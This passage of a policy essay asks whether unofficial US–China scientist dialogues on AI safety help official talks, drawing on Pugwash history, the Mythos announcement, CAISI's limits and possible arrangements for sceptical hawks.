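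Still, governments have long known that rivals need a way to explain accidents to each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, so the Treasury could have proposed a similar line for AI incidents without drawing on scientists' work.

Anthropic's Mythos model is a much simpler explanation for why the official talks returned when they did. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company wouldn't release the model publicly. Seventeen days later a US Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda of the Beijing summit. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* credits the model, and MacCarthy and Schonander also call the announcement the turning point. The Geopolitechs writer takes part in Track 2 exchanges and enjoys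 them, so had good reason to credit them instead.

For two years before Mythos, the ideas were available but the governments didn't meet. Xiao Qian, who helps to lead the Tsinghua centre, wrote in Foreign Policy in August 2026 that IDAIS and the Track 2 dialogues were already discussing many of the issues proposed for the official talks, and that the main obstacles were "less technical than political". Kyle Chan of Brookings told the panel that China Daily covered that official talks matter because they bring a "green light from the top in China". Scientists can have a list of subjects ready for when the presidents want one, but they didn't create the presidents' interest in 2026.

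### Pugwash and the Cold War treaties

Supporters of IDAIS often cite the Pugwash conferences, which grew out of a 1955 appeal by Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, writes that Pugwash helped bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. He isn't a neutral judge of the comparison, because he edits Noema, a magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice.

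The test ban shows how hard it is to tell whether an unofficial proposal that influenced negotiations also helped cause the agreement. American, British and Soviet officials had been negotiating a ban since 1958, and their main dispute was over how to detect secret underground tests. At a Pugwash conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic earthquake detectors, known as "black boxes". That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea and offered Kennedy a few of these stations on Soviet soil, together with two or three inspections a year. Washington wanted more inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed in August 1963 left out underground tests, so it needed neither inspectors nor black boxes.

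The ABM Treaty of 1972 is a better example of persuasion. In 1964 American scientists argued at Pugwash that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. The Soviets thought defence was plainly a good thing and were unconvinced, and Premier Alexei Kosygin still defended that view when he met President Johnson in 1967. Five years later Moscow agreed to strict limits on missile defences. But American officials had been pressing the same argument, and the cost of the defences and doubts about whether they would work also mattered. As with the 2024 nuclear statement, the idea was American, and both private and official Americans put it to the other side.

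The Soviet government tightly controlled its participants. They needed the Party's permission to travel, and the Academy of Sciences, a state institution, organised the delegations. Unlike their American colleagues, Soviet scientists could not go home and denounce their own government's nuclear policy. But because they were close to the leadership, they could also take American arguments to people no American scientist could reach.

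American hawks of the time noticed the control and distrusted the conferences because of it. In 1961 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which investigated communist influence, published a staff analysis that treated the conferences as an opening for Soviet propaganda. The subcommittee had already investigated Linus Pauling, the Nobel-winning chemist, over a petition against nuclear testing signed by thousands of scientists. Senator Thomas Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat and fierce anti-communist, presided when it questioned Pauling in 1960.

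In May 1963 Dodd and Senator Hubert Humphrey sponsored a resolution calling for a ban on tests in the atmosphere and under water. The governments signed a very similar treaty in August. Dodd is an early example of the preference that Bessent's remarks suggest. He deeply distrusted scientists who campaigned against testing, but he could support a deal between governments that protected American interests. As with Bessent, this is an inference from separate episodes.

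The subcommittee was right that the Soviet participants weren't free. But hawks who accepted the treaty had no reason to regret the black-box proposal, which had at least drawn Khrushchev into discussing inspections. The scientists also didn't commit Washington to anything. The worst confusion over inspections seems to have come from the official side. Khrushchev believed that Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, had hinted that Washington would accept three or four inspections a year, which Dean denied.

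### Can officials manage without scientists?

Governments now have their own experts, so hawks could accept all this and still say that scientists are no longer necessary. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, in which the people who know how to test advanced AI models have little power and the people with power don't know how to test them.

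Within the US government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department, has the most AI expertise. Leading companies voluntarily let it evaluate their models, but it can't stop a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. The Treasury, which leads the talks with China, has a small staff and little experience with AI.

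The Chinese foreign ministry has a similar problem. It represents China in AI talks but depends on outside experts, including Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua, and can't give orders to the ministries that manage the AI industry. China's AI safety association doesn't test models itself, though some of its members do.

Accounts differ on who was to blame for the problems at the Geneva talks. MacCarthy and Schonander say the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted into trade complaints. The R Street Institute also blames Beijing for sending non-technical people. Asia Society thinks neither side sent the right people, and that the channel ended with the Biden administration mainly because generalists from the White House and State Department ran it. Trump's lack of interest probably mattered more than who ran the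 channel.

Governments could send their own scientists to the talks, as MacCarthy and Schonander recommend. The United States has such scientists at CAISI and at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Hawks should like this approach because these scientists have clearances, answer to the president and understand the subject. The need for scientists in official talks is therefore not a reason for scientists to meet on their own.

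It works less well on the Chinese side. Asia Society names Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as the likeliest source of the expertise and trust that an official channel would need. It advises Americans to get to know this network, which CAISI and other US officials have not seriously done. Its analysts will watch whether Zeng joins the Chinese delegation. If he does, Bessent's team may discuss AI safety with him, even though Bessent criticised his appearance before a Senate panel. Hawks could welcome that without contradicting themselves, since Zeng would then be openly speaking for Beijing.

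Former officials and Track 2 participants also judge the same subjects differently. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, polled seven former officials who had negotiated with China and six people from Track 2 dialogues and AI safety work. He published the results in the newsletter ChinaTalk shortly before the September summit. Each respondent rated twelve subjects from 1 to 5 on how valuable cooperation would be and how feasible it was for governments.

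The former officials and the Track 2 group both thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials rated only nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software as more likely than not to be feasible. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every subject. The subjects rated highest on value and feasibility combined were weapons risks from AI models, biosecurity controls, non-state actors and nuclear risk.

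Kimmel's results can't settle much, because they come from thirteen people he found mostly through his own contacts. The former officials have watched agreements with China fail, which may make their judgment sound or too pessimistic. A hawk would take the result as a warning against letting scientists judge what Beijing will accept. But the former officials' ratings also suggest that Washington might give up early on subjects such as self-copying. There, the first useful step is to find out whether the other side has seen the same problem, and people who don't have to deliver an agreement are freer to ask.

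Unofficial experts can also clarify terms before they cause trouble. Kimmel warns that when Chinese leaders call for AI that is "secure and controllable", they may mean protection from foreign threats as well as protection for users. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who took part in the Thailand series, said the Americans and Chinese had talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both sides wrote down their definitions. Officials could do this work too, but it is slow. The five main nuclear powers took about ten years to agree on a glossary of nuclear terms.

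### Arrangements that might satisfy a hawk

Some hawks object to any discussion with people who answer to the Chinese Communist Party, so no change of format will satisfy them. Others worry about supervision, leaks or confusion over who speaks for Washington. Some arrangements would ease those worries, and most of them already exist somewhere.

Government briefings, like the Thailand team's at the Pentagon, are the easiest option. Officials could tell participants which subjects to avoid and what to listen for. One member of that team assumed that someone on the Chinese side was collecting information at every meeting, and didn't mind, because the Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing. But briefings compromise participants' independence. Americans who brief the Pentagon look more like its agents, and some scientists would refuse to take part on those terms. Their Chinese counterparts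 might also become more guarded.

Hosts could also publish the guest list. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations names both delegations to its digital economy dialogue but keeps the discussions off the record. The risk of being named falls mainly on individuals. Xiao Qian writes that researchers worry that attending such meetings could bring them political trouble or make future travel harder. A young Chinese scientist without the protection of a Turing Award might stay home, leaving the meeting to well-connected people like Xue, whose independence hawks already doubt.

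Vetting agendas would deal with leaks most directly. A host could clear the subjects with the State Department or CAISI and stick to those that need only published information. But an agency that approves an agenda becomes partly responsible for it, and cautious officials tend to say no. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began when few officials thought much about AI, and according to Geopolitechs, the Trump administration was cold towards AI safety talks for most of its first year. If organisers had needed approval in 2025, there might have been no meetings while the governments weren't talking. Voluntary advice on agendas would avoid that veto but give hawks less assurance.

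Another option is Track 1.5 dialogue, which includes some serving officials. In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, Xu and Sun (2024) want more such meetings, as well as more scientists and industry experts in Track 2. A series can also move between formats. The American participants in NTI's second US–China dialogue on preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear use, a Track 2 meeting, left with an invitation to a Track 1.5 arms control forum in Changsha (NTI, 2026).

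Officials in the room can correct a false impression immediately, but they also make people careful. An American recalled that a Chinese official in the Thailand series once proposed a "75% safety level" for a weapon. When the Americans objected to a one-in-four risk of an accident, he asked whether the cost was one dead American. He may have been joking, and the exchange was tense, but the Americans learned something from it that no official summary would have contained. He would probably have kept quiet if American officials had been taking notes.

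Track 1.5 dialogues, which include serving officials, are also easier for a government to shut down. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several official dialogues, including talks on climate change. In a similar crisis, serving officials would have to stay away from a private meeting, while scholars could still go. A hawk who wants to punish Beijing's behaviour by cutting contact may prefer Track 1.5 for that reason. But it would lack the main advantage of private dialogues, which continued while the official talks on AI were suspended.

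Kimmel suggests that Washington ask for public comments on the AI talks, as it did for a new US–China trade board after the May summit. Without meeting anyone Chinese, companies and scientists could say which risks require China's cooperation. This would take little effort, but Beijing can read public comments too, and the government would learn nothing from them about what Chinese scientists think.

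Hawks who want scientists under the closest control can put them in the official delegation. Washington and Moscow did this in the summer of 1958, when they appointed scientists to a conference in Geneva on how to detect nuclear tests. The scientists agreed on a worldwide network of about 170 monitoring posts on land. A few months later, new American test data showed that underground explosions were harder to detect than the scientists had thought. Washington wanted to reopen the question, and Moscow accused it of going back on its word. If the scientists had made the same mistake at Pugwash, an unofficial dialogue, the American government could have ignored it.
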